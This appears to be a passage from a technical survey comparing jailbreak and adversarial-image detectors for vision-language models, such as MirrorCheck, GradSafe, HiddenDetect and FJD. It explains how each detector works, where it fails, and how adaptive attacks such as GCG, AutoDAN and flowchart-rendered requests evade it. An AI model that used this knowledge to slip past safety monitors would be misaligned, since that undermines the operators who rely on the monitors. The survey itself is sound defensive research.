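Fares and colleagues tested seven vision-language models on sets of 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. AttackVLM is a targeted attack. Its transfer variant optimizes the image on a substitute encoder, and its query variant also uses the victim model's responses. Attack-Bard and Attack-MMFM are untargeted. The main version of the detector, Stochastic MirrorCheck, picks its generator and encoders at random for each input.

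These are some of the detection accuracies:

| Model and task | Attack | Stochastic MirrorCheck | CIDER | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser, captions | AttackVLM, transfer | 95% | 84% | 81% |
| BLIP-2, captions | AttackVLM, query | 99% | 77% | 80% |
| Img2Prompt, questions | AttackVLM, transfer | 90% | 83% | 83% |
| LLaVA, questions | Attack-MMFM | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| OpenFlamingo, questions | Attack-MMFM | 81% | 84% | 87% |
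| MiniGPT-4, questions | AttackVLM, transfer | 67% | 85% | 85% |

MirrorCheck outperformed the alternatives on only some models, although Fares and colleagues say it does so consistently. On OpenFlamingo and MiniGPT-4, both CIDER and JailGuard did better. Across the full results, Stochastic MirrorCheck scored 93% to 99% when models wrote captions or descriptions and 67% to 92% when they answered questions. An answer usually describes less of the picture than a caption does, so the generator has less information about the picture. The attacks also differed between models, so the task may not explain the whole gap.

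MirrorCheck can also check an image classifier, by generating an image of the class it predicts. On two classifiers, MirrorCheck's detection accuracy ranged from about 72% to 86%, depending on the attack.

CIDER classified 77% to 87% of the inputs in this test correctly, even though the attacks were meant to produce wrong captions and had no harmful query for the images to absorb. Its rule therefore seems to react to optimized pixel changes more generally. That would make it useful against more perturbation attacks than its developers had in mind, but not against attacks that don't optimize the pixels.

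The full procedure took about 15 seconds per image, roughly 5 to generate the picture and 10 to compare it with the original. Reducing the generator from 50 steps to 10 cut the total to 1.2 seconds. Fares and colleagues describe the resulting loss of accuracy as small.

### Why MirrorCheck uses several encoders

When MirrorCheck relies on a single encoder, it can score attacked images as better matches than clean ones. In the transfer attack, the attacker adjusts the image until a substitute encoder places it near a picture of the false caption. If MirrorCheck uses the same encoder, it will also score the attacked image as similar to the picture its generator draws from that caption, so the attack passes.

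On UniDiffuser with the encoder CLIP ViT-B/32, attacked images had a higher average similarity (0.807) than clean ones (0.750), and accuracy fell to 36.6%. The four other CLIP encoders reached 87% to 92% on the same attack, and an average over all five reached 87%. The average protects against one compromised encoder but does slightly worse than the best encoder alone.

The encoder is probably only part of the explanation. When Fares and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with UniDiffuser's own generator, ViT-B/32 scored attacked and clean images almost the same, and accuracy was 47%. With ControlNet, another generator, attacked images again scored clearly lower than clean ones, and accuracy rose to 89.5%. They don't discuss why the generator matters so much here, but the difference means a threshold chosen for one combination of encoder and generator can fail for another.

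Stochastic MirrorCheck picks its encoders at random from a larger pool and adds a little random noise to their parameters before each use. This should also make it harder for an attacker to prepare, because the image must pass under many possible versions of the detector.

Fares and colleagues tested their detector against two attacks that optimize against it. Gradients normally can't pass through the caption's words to the generated picture, so they trained a small network that translates the captioning model's internal values into the generator's input. Against the first attack, detection accuracy was above 98% with seven or more encoders, but this test used only ten image and target pairs.

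The second attack, which has a different objective, did better. When MirrorCheck used one encoder and the attacker knew it, accuracy was 55%, close to guessing, and the random noise didn't help. Accuracy was 90% when the attacker had to optimize against a different encoder. With five encoders, all known to the attacker, it was 75% without the noise and 85% with it. Using several encoders helps, but MirrorCheck's resistance depends heavily on the attack and on keeping some of the encoders secret.

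### Why a misleading caption is not a jailbreak

Fares and colleagues give a good reason why evading MirrorCheck should be hard. To force a false caption, an attacker must make the model describe something that isn't in the picture, but the description must match the picture to get past MirrorCheck, and an attacker can rarely meet both requirements.

A jailbreak has no such conflict, because the attacker wants an answer to a harmful request and may not care how the model describes the image. If a perturbed photograph of a dog makes the model more compliant but the model still identifies it as a dog, the caption will be correct and the generated picture will match. The detector could use the model's answer instead of a caption, but it might then also flag harmless answers that don't describe the picture, such as a date or a short poem.

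Researchers who use MirrorCheck on jailbreaks therefore have to adapt it. When Liang and colleagues later included it in a comparison of jailbreak detectors, they had each model under test caption the images. MirrorCheck's strong results against misleading images don't show how well this adapted version should work.

### Later detectors that use a second view

*VALD* (Kadvil and Tal, 2026) needs no training, but it is meant to detect images that push a model towards plausible wrong answers rather than jailbreaks. It first checks whether an image stays consistent under transformations that preserve its content, which quickly clears most clean inputs. For harder cases, it looks for discrepancies among text embeddings. It also tries to recover the correct answer.

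In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the vision-language model transcribe the text in an image and restate the request in plain language. A separate safety classifier then screens this second view of the input without comparing it with the original. The classifiers were trained on labeled examples, so the complete system isn't learning-free, but its results show what a second view can contribute when an attacker renders a request as an image.

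Text-only classifiers blocked none of these rendered requests, because the harmful part was in the image. When they were also given the transcription, they blocked 67% to 90%. The share of harmless inputs they blocked also rose, by 9 percentage points for one classifier and 70 for another. These harmless inputs came from a benchmark of requests that look risky but aren't, so the increase would probably be smaller on everyday traffic.

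The benefit was also smaller when the attacker could choose among methods. The study used eleven attacks that disguise a request and counted the request as answered if any of them succeeded. On Qwen2.5-VL, the attacker succeeded on 89% of requests without a defense and on 68% when the best classifier screened the restated text. Screening the original transcription as well reduced this to 43%, but the system then refused 83% of the harmless requests. The study excludes attacks on pixels because they contain no readable request to recover, so its attacks barely overlap with those in CIDER's tests.

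The same study lists ReCon (He et al., 2026) among detectors that check consistency by reconstructing a second view, but leaves it out of the experiments because no public code was available. The classification is doubtful because ReCon's full title describes an active defense by "reverse safety concept injection", which suggests that it intervenes in the model rather than comparing two views.

### The assumption behind consistency checks

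CIDER, MirrorCheck and VALD all rely on an attack leaving a mismatch between two views of one input, but the mismatch differs. CIDER checks whether an image is suspiciously close to the user's text and becomes less close after denoising, while MirrorCheck checks whether an image is too far from the model's description of it. An attack can produce one of these signs without the other. A harmless image can also show either sign if the denoiser blurs real detail or the picture drawn for comparison is poor.

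Some attacks may produce neither optimized noise nor disagreement between the views. For example, if an attacker draws a harmful request as a flowchart, the image contains no optimized noise for a denoiser to remove. The model can correctly describe the image as a flowchart, and a generator can draw another one, so all the views may agree even though the flowchart asks for something harmful.

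## Developers' tests of rules that read the model's internal signals

Comparing an image with its description may not reveal a request that an attacker has hidden in a flowchart, but the model may still react to the request internally, even if it answers. Three learning-free detectors look for this reaction. GradSafe-Zero and HiddenDetect read values from inside the model. Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), which Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, measures how confidently the model begins its answer.

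| Detector | What it reads | What its designers chose by hand | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe-Zero | gradients for the reply "Sure" | the reply, four reference prompts and two cutoffs | all the parameters, with gradients |
| HiddenDetect | hidden states at the end of the prompt | a list of refusal words and twelve prompts for choosing layers | the hidden states, and the matrix that turns them into words |
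| FJD | the probability of the first output token | an instruction added to the prompt | output probabilities only |

### How GradSafe-Zero works

A model's parameters are the billions of numbers that its developers adjust in training. To adjust them, a program computes a loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to a desired text. It then computes a gradient, which has one number for each parameter. Each number shows how the loss would change if its parameter increased slightly. GradSafe also computes a gradient but does not change the parameters.

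For every prompt x, GradSafe uses "Sure" as the desired reply. If "Sure" is a single token, the loss is

L(x) = −log Pr("Sure" | x)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gives "Sure" a probability of 50%, and 4.61 if the probability is 1%. Xie and colleagues conjecture that making a safety-trained model say "Sure" to an unsafe request means working against its safety training. The gradients for different unsafe requests should therefore point in similar directions on some parameters, and the gradients for safe requests shouldn't share this pattern.

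GradSafe finds those parameters in advance, using two unsafe and two safe reference prompts. One of the unsafe prompts plainly asks for fake news. The other adapts a template from a website where people shared jailbreaks, so the designers did use one real jailbreak format. The safe prompts ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets. The procedure has five steps:

1. GradSafe computes the gradient for each reference prompt and cuts it into slices, each of which is one row or column of a parameter matrix.
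2. For each slice k, it averages the gradients of the two unsafe prompts to get a reference rₖ.
3. It measures how much closer the unsafe prompts are to the reference than the safe ones.
4. It keeps the slices where this gap exceeds 1.
5. For a new prompt, it computes the cosine similarity to the reference on each of those slices, averages the results, and flags the prompt if the average exceeds 0.25.

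If gₖ(x) is slice k of the gradient for prompt x, and K is the set of slices kept, the gap and the score are

gapₖ = mean of cos(gₖ(u), rₖ) over unsafe prompts u − mean of cos(gₖ(s), rₖ) over safe prompts s

score(x) = (1/|K|) · Σ cos(gₖ(x), rₖ), summed over k in K

Three slices with invented values show how the selection works:

| Slice | Unsafe prompts | Safe prompts | Gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
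| A | 0.90, 0.80 | −0.30, −0.20 | 1.10 | keep |
| B | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.25 | drop |
| C | 0.75, 0.70 | 0.00, 0.10 | 0.68 | drop |

On slice B, all four prompts produce similar gradients, so the slice is little help in telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. Slice C separates them, but not by enough. A cosine can't exceed 1, so a gap above 1 requires the safe prompts' gradients to point away from the reference on average. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, about 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns, roughly 200,000 slices in total, had a gap above 1.

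The selection is less strict about agreement between the unsafe prompts, because the reference is their average. If the two prompts' gradients for a slice are equal in length and at right angles, their cosine with each other is 0, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with their average. The slice would still pass if the safe prompts' average cosine were below −0.29. With only two unsafe prompts, some of the selected slices may reflect the prompts' incidental wording.

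### GradSafe's results on text

Xie and colleagues report AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and recall is the true positive rate. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random one scores the share of unsafe prompts in the dataset, so scores on different datasets are hard to compare.

The developers used two text benchmarks, ToxicChat and XSTest. XSTest contains 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones, so a random detector would score about 0.44 on it. The safe questions are designed to reveal needless refusals.

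| Detector | AUPRC on ToxicChat | AUPRC on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe-Zero | 0.755 | 0.936 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.889 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.604 | 0.779 |
| Perspective API | 0.487 | 0.713 |

Llama Guard is Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 10,000 prompts and responses to recognize unsafe content. GradSafe-Zero outperformed it on both benchmarks using the ordinary chat version of Llama 2 and four prompts.

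With the threshold at 0.25, GradSafe-Zero caught 67% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat, and 75% of the prompts it flagged were toxic. On XSTest, it caught 95% of the unsafe questions, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 32 of the 250 safe ones, or 13%. When asked directly whether each question was safe, the same Llama 2 model wrongly flagged about 191 of the safe ones. Its gradients therefore separated safe from unsafe questions much better than its answers did. GPT-4, asked the same way, did slightly better than GradSafe-Zero on XSTest.

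We can learn little about jailbreaks from these results, because the XSTest questions are plainly worded and Xie and colleagues don't score the jailbreaks in ToxicChat separately. Neither benchmark includes images.

### What GradSafe's score depends on

GradSafe needs a model with safety training. When Xie and colleagues replaced the chat version of Llama 2 with the version from before safety training, the AUPRC on XSTest fell from 0.936 to 0.574. This supports their conjecture that the gradients reflect a conflict with safety training. It also suggests that GradSafe would work less well on a model with weak safety training, or on kinds of input the training didn't cover.

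The choice of reply also affects detection. Replacing "Sure" with "I'm sorry" gave an AUPRC of 0.914, but the neutral reply "I" gave only 0.687. The designers had expected both "Sure" and "I'm sorry" to work because they thought a clear acceptance or a clear refusal would engage the parameters involved in safety.

The developers tested the reference prompts by drawing replacements at random from pools of ten safe and ten unsafe prompts. With two unsafe prompts, the AUPRC averaged 0.911 (standard deviation 0.042). With five, it averaged 0.928 and varied half as much. Changing the safe prompts made almost no difference. The detector's performance therefore depends mainly on which unsafe prompts its designers pick, although even random pairs worked well on XSTest. The unsafe pool consisted mostly of plain requests, as XSTest does, so this experiment doesn't show how the choice would affect detection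 of unfamiliar attacks.

Selecting slices also helped. Without that step, GradSafe-Zero compared the whole gradient at once and its AUPRC on ToxicChat fell from 0.755 to 0.633.

GradSafe-Adapt, the trained variant, can give some slices more weight than others. Trained on ToxicChat, it reached an AUPRC of 0.816 on that benchmark's test set. With 20% of the training data, it did about as well as Llama Guard fine-tuned on all of it. Neither result is evidence for learning-free detection. Training on labeled prompts doesn't guarantee that the detector works on new attacks either. Liang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.06 for GradSafe-Adapt on one perturbation attack.

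GradSafe requires access to a model's gradients, so Xie and colleagues couldn't run it on GPT-4. An operator could screen prompts with an open model such as Llama 2 and send the approved ones to a closed model, but GradSafe would then measure the open model's reaction instead of the closed model's.

### How HiddenDetect works

HiddenDetect was designed for vision-language models. It looks for signs of refusal as the model processes the prompt, before the model writes an answer, and it doesn't need gradients.

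To produce each token, a language model multiplies the hidden state of its last layer by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. HiddenDetect applies the same matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers and checks whether refusal words score highly.

To build the list of refusal words, Jiang and colleagues first collected the model's replies to harmful prompts with images and picked out frequent refusal words. They then looked at the five highest-scoring tokens in each layer, added any that suggested refusal, and repeated this until few new ones appeared.

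HiddenDetect's published list has 20 entries. Some are typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". Others relate to danger or wrongdoing, such as "deadly", "criminal" and "conspiracy", so HiddenDetect doesn't measure refusal alone. A harmless question about crime or danger might also raise its score, but the developers didn't test individual words on the list.

The refusal vector r has a 1 for each token on the list and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. At each layer l, HiddenDetect takes the logits hₗ for the last token of the prompt and computes

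Fₗ = (hₗ · r) / (‖hₗ‖ ‖r‖)

This is a cosine similarity. Since r contains only ones and zeros, Fₗ is the sum of the logits of the listed tokens, divided by the length of hₗ and by the square root of the number of tokens on the list. All the listed tokens count equally, even if some are better signs of a refusal than others.

Next, HiddenDetect needs to know which layers to read. The designers ran six unsafe and six safe prompts through the model, averaged the similarities for each group, and subtracted:

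F′ₗ = mean Fₗ over unsafe prompts − mean Fₗ over safe prompts

They selected the range from the first to the last layer where F′ₗ is larger than in the model's final layer. For a new input, the score is the area under the curve of Fₗ across that range. If the range runs from layer s to layer e, the area is

score = Σ (Fₗ + Fₗ₊₁) / 2, summed over l from s to e − 1

As an example, here are invented values for a model with six layers:

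| Layer | Mean for unsafe prompts | Mean for safe prompts | Difference F′ | New jailbreak | New harmless input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.008 |

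The difference in the final layer is 0.004, and only layers 2, 3 and 4 have larger differences. The new jailbreak's score is (0.008 + 0.012)/2 + (0.012 + 0.014)/2 = 0.023, and the harmless input's score is 0.012. A threshold of 0.018 would separate them. In HiddenDetect, the operator chooses this threshold.

The jailbreak in this example has a weaker refusal signal than the unsafe reference prompts, as did the real jailbreaks that Jiang and colleagues measured. This makes jailbreaks harder to detect with a rule that flags strong refusal signals. The rule works only as long as a disguised request still produces a stronger signal than a harmless question. An attack that suppressed the signal completely would be more dangerous and harder for HiddenDetect to catch.

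### HiddenDetect's results

Jiang and colleagues tested three vision-language models on four sets of inputs. Two sets draw on FigStep, an attack that renders a harmful request as text in an image. MM-SafetyBench presents requests as rendered text, generated pictures, or both. The harmless inputs for both image tests came from MM-Vet, the benchmark on which CIDER raised many false alarms.

| Test set | Harmful inputs | Harmless inputs | AUROC on LLaVA | AUROC on CogVLM | AUROC on Qwen-VL |
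|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | unsafe questions, text only | safe questions that may sound unsafe | 0.868 | 0.834 | 0.762 |
| FigTxt | FigStep's text requests | 300 safe questions, half of them phrased like FigStep's | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.866 |
| MM-SafetyBench | rendered text and generated pictures | MM-Vet | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.910 |
| FigImg | FigStep's rendered requests | MM-Vet | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.764 |

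The average AUROC was 0.922 on LLaVA, 0.903 on CogVLM and 0.826 on Qwen-VL. GradSafe came second in the main comparison, with averages of 0.798, 0.776 and 0.721.

The near-perfect scores on MM-SafetyBench probably overstate how well HiddenDetect detects harm. The attacks share layouts and stock phrases that ordinary MM-Vet questions lack, so HiddenDetect may partly be detecting the format. FigTxt is less prone to this problem because half of its harmless questions imitate FigStep's wording, and HiddenDetect still did well on it. A comparable image test would put harmless text in the same layouts as the attacks.

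The test attacks also resemble the examples the designers used to choose layers. One of the six unsafe examples refers to an image containing an empty numbered list, as FigStep's prompts do. Two others refer to a phrase at the bottom of the image, which is wording that MM-SafetyBench uses.

The choice of layers affected the results considerably. On one version of LLaVA, the procedure selected layers 16 to 29. Jiang and colleagues compared using these layers with using all layers and using only those outside the range. Here they summed the similarities instead of computing the area, so the scores differ slightly from the main results.

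| Layers used | FigTxt | FigImg | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected layers | 0.925 | 0.830 | 0.977 |
| All layers | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.960 |
| Only the other layers | 0.630 | 0.502 | 0.750 |

On FigImg, the layers outside the range performed no better than chance, so an operator who chose the wrong layers could lose nearly all the signal. On MM-SafetyBench, results would hardly differ between reading the selected layers and reading all of them.

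In another experiment, the developers scaled up the weights in layers 16 to 29 and counted how many harmless queries containing suspicious words the model refused. The number rose from 33 to 47 when they scaled the weights by 1.1, and to 49 at 1.2. This suggests these layers influence refusals and don't merely correlate with them.

Jiang and colleagues also plotted hidden states for FigStep attacks and MM-Vet inputs on LLaVA. The two groups were furthest apart in layers 22 to 24, but many harmful inputs had weaker refusal signals than harmless ones in the final layer. They describe the plot inconsistently, first saying that the harmful inputs move towards refusal and then that the harmless inputs have the stronger refusal signal in layers 22 to 24. The second statement may be a mistake, since it would reverse the detector's rule.

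None of the image tests used a perturbation attack, although an attacker with access to the model could optimize an image to lower the refusal signal directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes unsafe prompts consistently produce distinct internal patterns, and that some attacks may escape detection by exploiting subtle boundaries between those patterns.

### How Free Jailbreak Detection works

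Of the three detectors, FJD needs the least access to the model. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before choosing the first token of its answer. FJD takes the highest of these probabilities as the model's confidence and flags the prompt if that confidence is too low.

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why jailbreaks should make a model less confident. The model's tendencies to follow the instructions and to refuse may compete, so refusal words remain likely even when it complies. The prompt may also be unlike anything in the training data, or draw the model's attention away from the request.

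FJD measures only the probability of the model's most likely first word, which can be high whether that word begins a refusal or an acceptance. It therefore lets a harmful request through whenever the model is confident in its first word. This does no harm if the model refuses, but it means FJD misses attacks that make the model comply confidently.

FJD puts a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", before the user's text to better separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. The instruction tends to raise the model's confidence more on harmless prompts than on jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues measured how much each part of the input influenced Vicuna's first output token and found that the instruction had more influence when the prompt was harmless. They infer that jailbreaks compete with the instruction for the model's attention.

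FJD also changes the temperature τ, a number by which it divides the logits z before converting them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(zⱼ/τ), summed over all tokens j

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. It never changes which token is the most likely, but it can change which of two prompts gets the more confident answer. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of three tokens:

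| Prompt | Logits | Confidence at τ = 1 | Confidence at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 1 | 0.731 | 0.619 |
| B | 10, 8, 8 | 0.787 | 0.576 |

Prompt A has one strong alternative to the most likely token, while prompt B has two weaker ones. Raising the temperature increases the combined probability of B's alternatives more, so the model becomes less confident on B than on A. If B is the jailbreak, this change corrects the ranking.

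The difference in confidence between harmless prompts and jailbreaks can be tiny. In one example on Llama 2, the confidence was 0.9999777 for a harmless prompt and 0.9999807 for a jailbreak. At a temperature of 1.25, these became 0.9998197 and 0.9998046, so the harmless prompt had the higher confidence, as it should, but only by about 0.000015.

The developers argue that a temperature above 1 should help because jailbreaks spread the remaining probability more evenly. This explanation doesn't hold for every model, since the best temperature was below 1 on two of the six models they tuned it for, at 0.35 for one version of Vicuna and 0.79 for one version of Guanaco.

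They also chose the temperature using training data that included attacks, so FJD isn't strictly learning-free. This probably had little effect on the results for the smaller Llama 2 model. Tuning on three different attacks gave temperatures between 1.18 and 1.37, and the AUROC on each of four test attacks changed by less than 0.01.

### FJD's results on text

Chen and colleagues tested FJD on two sizes each of Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco, mostly with harmful requests from AdvBench. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks through repeated mutation and selection. Cipher has the model communicate in code. The tests also included 28 kinds of handwritten attack, which either set the model's instructions against its safety training or use formats that the training didn't cover. The table gives the AUROC:

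| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Guanaco 7B | Guanaco 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.958 | 0.921 | 0.796 | 0.937 | 0.895 | 0.747 |
| Handwritten, conflicting instructions | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.805 | 0.949 | 0.831 | 0.844 |
| Handwritten, unusual formats | 0.955 | 0.944 | 0.794 | 0.951 | 0.888 | 0.840 |
| Cipher | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.830 | 0.822 |
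| GCG | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.725 | 0.783 | 0.952 | 0.712 |

FJD worked well on Llama 2 but less consistently on the other models. At the thresholds used for AutoDAN, the false positive rate ranged from 10% on the larger Llama 2 to 44% on the larger Guanaco. The harmless prompts came from general conversations, reasoning problems and language tests, none of which were designed to resemble jailbreaks. Harmless prompts that look more like jailbreaks could produce more false positives.

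The instruction contributed much more than the temperature. These are the AUROC values for AutoDAN on the smaller version of each model:

| Version of the rule | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 0.874 | 0.162 | 0.659 |
| With temperature | 0.887 | 0.171 | 0.708 |
| With instruction | 0.944 | 0.786 | 0.845 |
| With both | 0.958 | 0.796 | 0.895 |

On Vicuna, the original ranking was reversed, because the model usually began its answers to AutoDAN prompts more confidently than its answers to harmless ones. This contradicts FJD's premise that jailbreaks make a model less confident at the start of its answer. A likely reason is that AutoDAN searches for prompts that make the model begin with a chosen phrase, which can increase that confidence.

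On the smaller Vicuna, FJD also did poorly against two handwritten attacks that dictate the opening words of the answer. It scored 0.624 and 0.561, its lowest results among the handwritten attacks on that model. But on the smaller Guanaco, the confidence rule ranked these two attacks correctly most of the time even without the instruction. The effect depends on how each model responds, so an operator can't assume that a rule tested on one model will work on another.

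FJD adds almost no delay because the operator can send the user the answer that the model generates with the instruction in place. In one test, the model took 394 seconds to answer the prompts without a detector and 396 with FJD, compared with 405 for GradSafe and 1,568 for SmoothLLM. But the instruction can change the answer. The answers with and without FJD had a similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical. Answers with FJD did better on one quality benchmark and slightly worse on another.

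FJD uses only output probabilities, so it can also run on closed models whose providers make those available. Chen and colleagues tested it on ChatGPT-3.5 with attacks they had developed on open models, and the AUROC was between 0.943 and 0.955.

An attacker who knows the rule can defeat it. When the developers adapted GCG to optimize against FJD on Vicuna, the AUROC fell to 0.476, slightly worse than guessing. The AUROC stayed around 0.9 when they prepared the attack on a different model. They suggest operators keep the detection method secret.

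FJD's developers also built FJD-LI, which replaces the written instruction with numbers trained on GCG and AutoDAN attacks. On the smaller Vicuna, this raised the AUROC from 0.796 to 0.997 for AutoDAN and from 0.863 to 0.931 for Cipher, which wasn't in the training data. FJD-LI is a learning-based detector, so these scores aren't evidence that the handwritten instruction works.

### FJD's test on images

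In an appendix, Chen and colleagues describe a preliminary test on one version of LLaVA. They used FigStep and MM-SafetyBench as attacks and took harmless questions from MM-Vet and another set of questions about images.

| Attack | AUROC for confidence alone | AUROC for FJD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 0.850 | 0.926 | 0.076 |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated picture | 0.665 | 0.709 | 0.044 |
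| MM-SafetyBench, rendered text | 0.597 | 0.740 | 0.143 |
| MM-SafetyBench, picture and text | 0.575 | 0.605 | 0.029 |

FJD worked well on FigStep but was only a little better than guessing on MM-SafetyBench inputs that combined a picture with rendered text. The developers blame the length of the image input. A vision-language model converts an image into many more tokens than a typical typed question contains, so a short instruction makes up a smaller part of the input and has less influence on the model's confidence.

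This could explain why the instruction helps less with images, but it doesn't explain why confidence alone was already a poor signal on MM-SafetyBench. The gains also varied widely, although every input contained an image. The test didn't vary the number of image tokens, so it didn't show whether length was responsible.

Another possibility is that the model begins answering some of these requests as it would an ordinary question. HiddenDetect scored 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench with a different version of LLaVA and a somewhat different set of harmless inputs. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model's hidden states can be used to tell an attack from ordinary questions even when the first word of its answer can't.

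## Comparisons of several detectors on the same attacks

Three studies ran several detectors on the same attacks and harmless inputs, but none is fully independent. Liang and colleagues proposed a rival detector, as did *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*. MMJ-Bench, a benchmark of attacks and defenses, shares two authors with CIDER. None of the three studies tested FJD.

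### Five detectors against six attacks

Liang and colleagues tested the detectors MirrorCheck, CIDER, JailGuard, GradSafe-Zero and HiddenDetect on LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM. They applied the attacks VAJM, UMK, FC-Attack, MML and JOOD to 400 harmful questions from MM-SafetyBench. For the HADES attack, they used its published dataset. The 400 harmless inputs came from MM-Vet2, a newer version of MM-Vet.

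They computed a separate AUROC for each attack against these harmless inputs. The table gives the average over the six attacks, followed by the worst result and the attack that produced it:

| Detector | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | 0.562; 0.357 (UMK) | 0.503; 0.263 (UMK) | 0.596; 0.431 (HADES) |
| CIDER | 0.443; 0.197 (MML) | 0.567; 0.150 (MML) | 0.485; 0.150 (UMK) |
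| JailGuard | 0.476; 0.345 (MML) | 0.477; 0.226 (MML) | 0.592; 0.396 (MML) |
| GradSafe-Zero | 0.635; 0.035 (UMK) | 0.941; 0.890 (JOOD) | 0.644; 0.356 (JOOD) |
| HiddenDetect | 0.823; 0.327 (MML) | 0.775; 0.570 (MML) | 0.829; 0.695 (MML) |

The detectors that use the model's internal signals did better. Over the three models, HiddenDetect averaged 0.81 and GradSafe 0.74, while MirrorCheck, JailGuard and CIDER averaged between 0.50 and 0.55, which is close to guessing.

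Some individual results were better than these averages. MirrorCheck reached 0.91 on VAJM with LLaVA, and CIDER reached 0.94 on FC-Attack with Qwen2.5-VL. CIDER's result is surprising because FC-Attack's flowcharts contain no optimized noise. CIDER's denoiser may blur the flowcharts' lettering, which would also make them less similar to the text.

CIDER detected about 80% of the attacked pairs in its developers' test, but it did much worse here on VAJM, the attack they designed it to catch. Its AUROC on VAJM was 0.30 with LLaVA and 0.43 with CogVLM, so it usually rated harmless inputs as more suspicious than attacks. One likely reason is that MM-Vet2's questions are about their pictures, unlike the clean pairs in the developers' test. But this can't be the whole explanation, because CIDER scored 0.72 on VAJM with Qwen2.5-VL against the same harmless inputs.

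### Reversed rankings

With 400 inputs in each class, a detector that assigns scores at random would usually have an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.54. Of the 90 combinations of detector, attack and model, 27 had an AUROC below 0.5, and 16 of those were well below the random range, at less than 0.4. For 12 of the 15 detector-model pairs, at least one attack produced an AUROC below 0.5.

GradSafe had the lowest result, with an AUROC of 0.0349 for UMK on LLaVA. This is far below chance, although Liang and colleagues describe it as a drop to "near-random levels". GradSafe scored a harmless input as more suspicious than a UMK attack in about 96.5% of pairs, so it separated the two groups very well but in the wrong order.

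Reversing the rule would raise GradSafe's AUROC for UMK to 0.965 but lower its AUROC for MML on the same model from 0.990 to 0.010.

The reversal on UMK also occurred with other test inputs. In a later run with more than 1,600 UMK attacks and 517 harmless inputs, GradSafe scored 0.032. In the October 2025 version of the work, Liang and colleagues used SEED-Bench, another collection of questions about images, as the harmless set, and GradSafe scored 0.056.

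The October version also gives 0.056 for GradSafe-Adapt, the trained variant, but this figure is less reliable. On LLaVA, the two variants' published scores match to four decimal places on all five attacks. Two different scoring methods are unlikely to produce such a match, so one row may be a copying error.

Whether GradSafe scores attacks above or below benign inputs also depends on the model. Its AUROC for UMK was 0.03 on LLaVA, 0.66 on CogVLM and 0.94 on Qwen2.5-VL. It separated MML attacks from benign inputs almost perfectly on all three models, while MML was the hardest attack for HiddenDetect on every model. A developer would therefore choose GradSafe after testing only on MML, but HiddenDetect after testing only on UMK with LLaVA.

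### GradSafe's strong results on Qwen2.5-VL

GradSafe's results on Qwen2.5-VL are evidence against the claim that hand-made rules always fail on varied attacks. Its AUROC averaged 0.941 across six attacks and never fell below 0.890. The attacks included optimized pixels, flowcharts and requests split between image and text, although GradSafe's designers had chosen its reference prompts for a text-only model.

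The larger run weakens this counterexample. GradSafe's average on Qwen2.5-VL fell to 0.876, mainly because its AUROC for FC-Attack dropped from 0.959 to 0.604. Its other five scores changed by about 0.02 or less.

Random sampling can't plausibly explain such a large drop for FC-Attack. If the original 400 attacks had been a random sample of the larger set, the two results should have differed by only a few hundredths. The added flowcharts, or the way GradSafe processed them, must have differed in some way. HiddenDetect's score for FC-Attack on the same model also fell, from 0.603 to 0.435.

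The larger run didn't lower every score. HiddenDetect's AUROC for MML on LLaVA rose from 0.327, well below chance, to 0.579, slightly above it. So for some combinations, even 400 examples of a single attack method didn't give a stable result. Liang and colleagues included only GradSafe and HiddenDetect in this run because slower detectors such as JailGuard would have taken too long.

### Few false alarms allowed

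The next table gives the share of attacks that each detector caught in Liang and colleagues' stricter test, at a false positive rate of 1%, and its running time:

| Detector | Attacks caught on LLaVA | On Qwen2.5-VL | On CogVLM | Seconds per input on the three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.0, 2.2, 3.1 |
| CIDER | 4.7% | 7.8% | 2.4% | 0.9, 0.8, 1.4 |
| JailGuard | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 15.2, 21.2, 16.4 |
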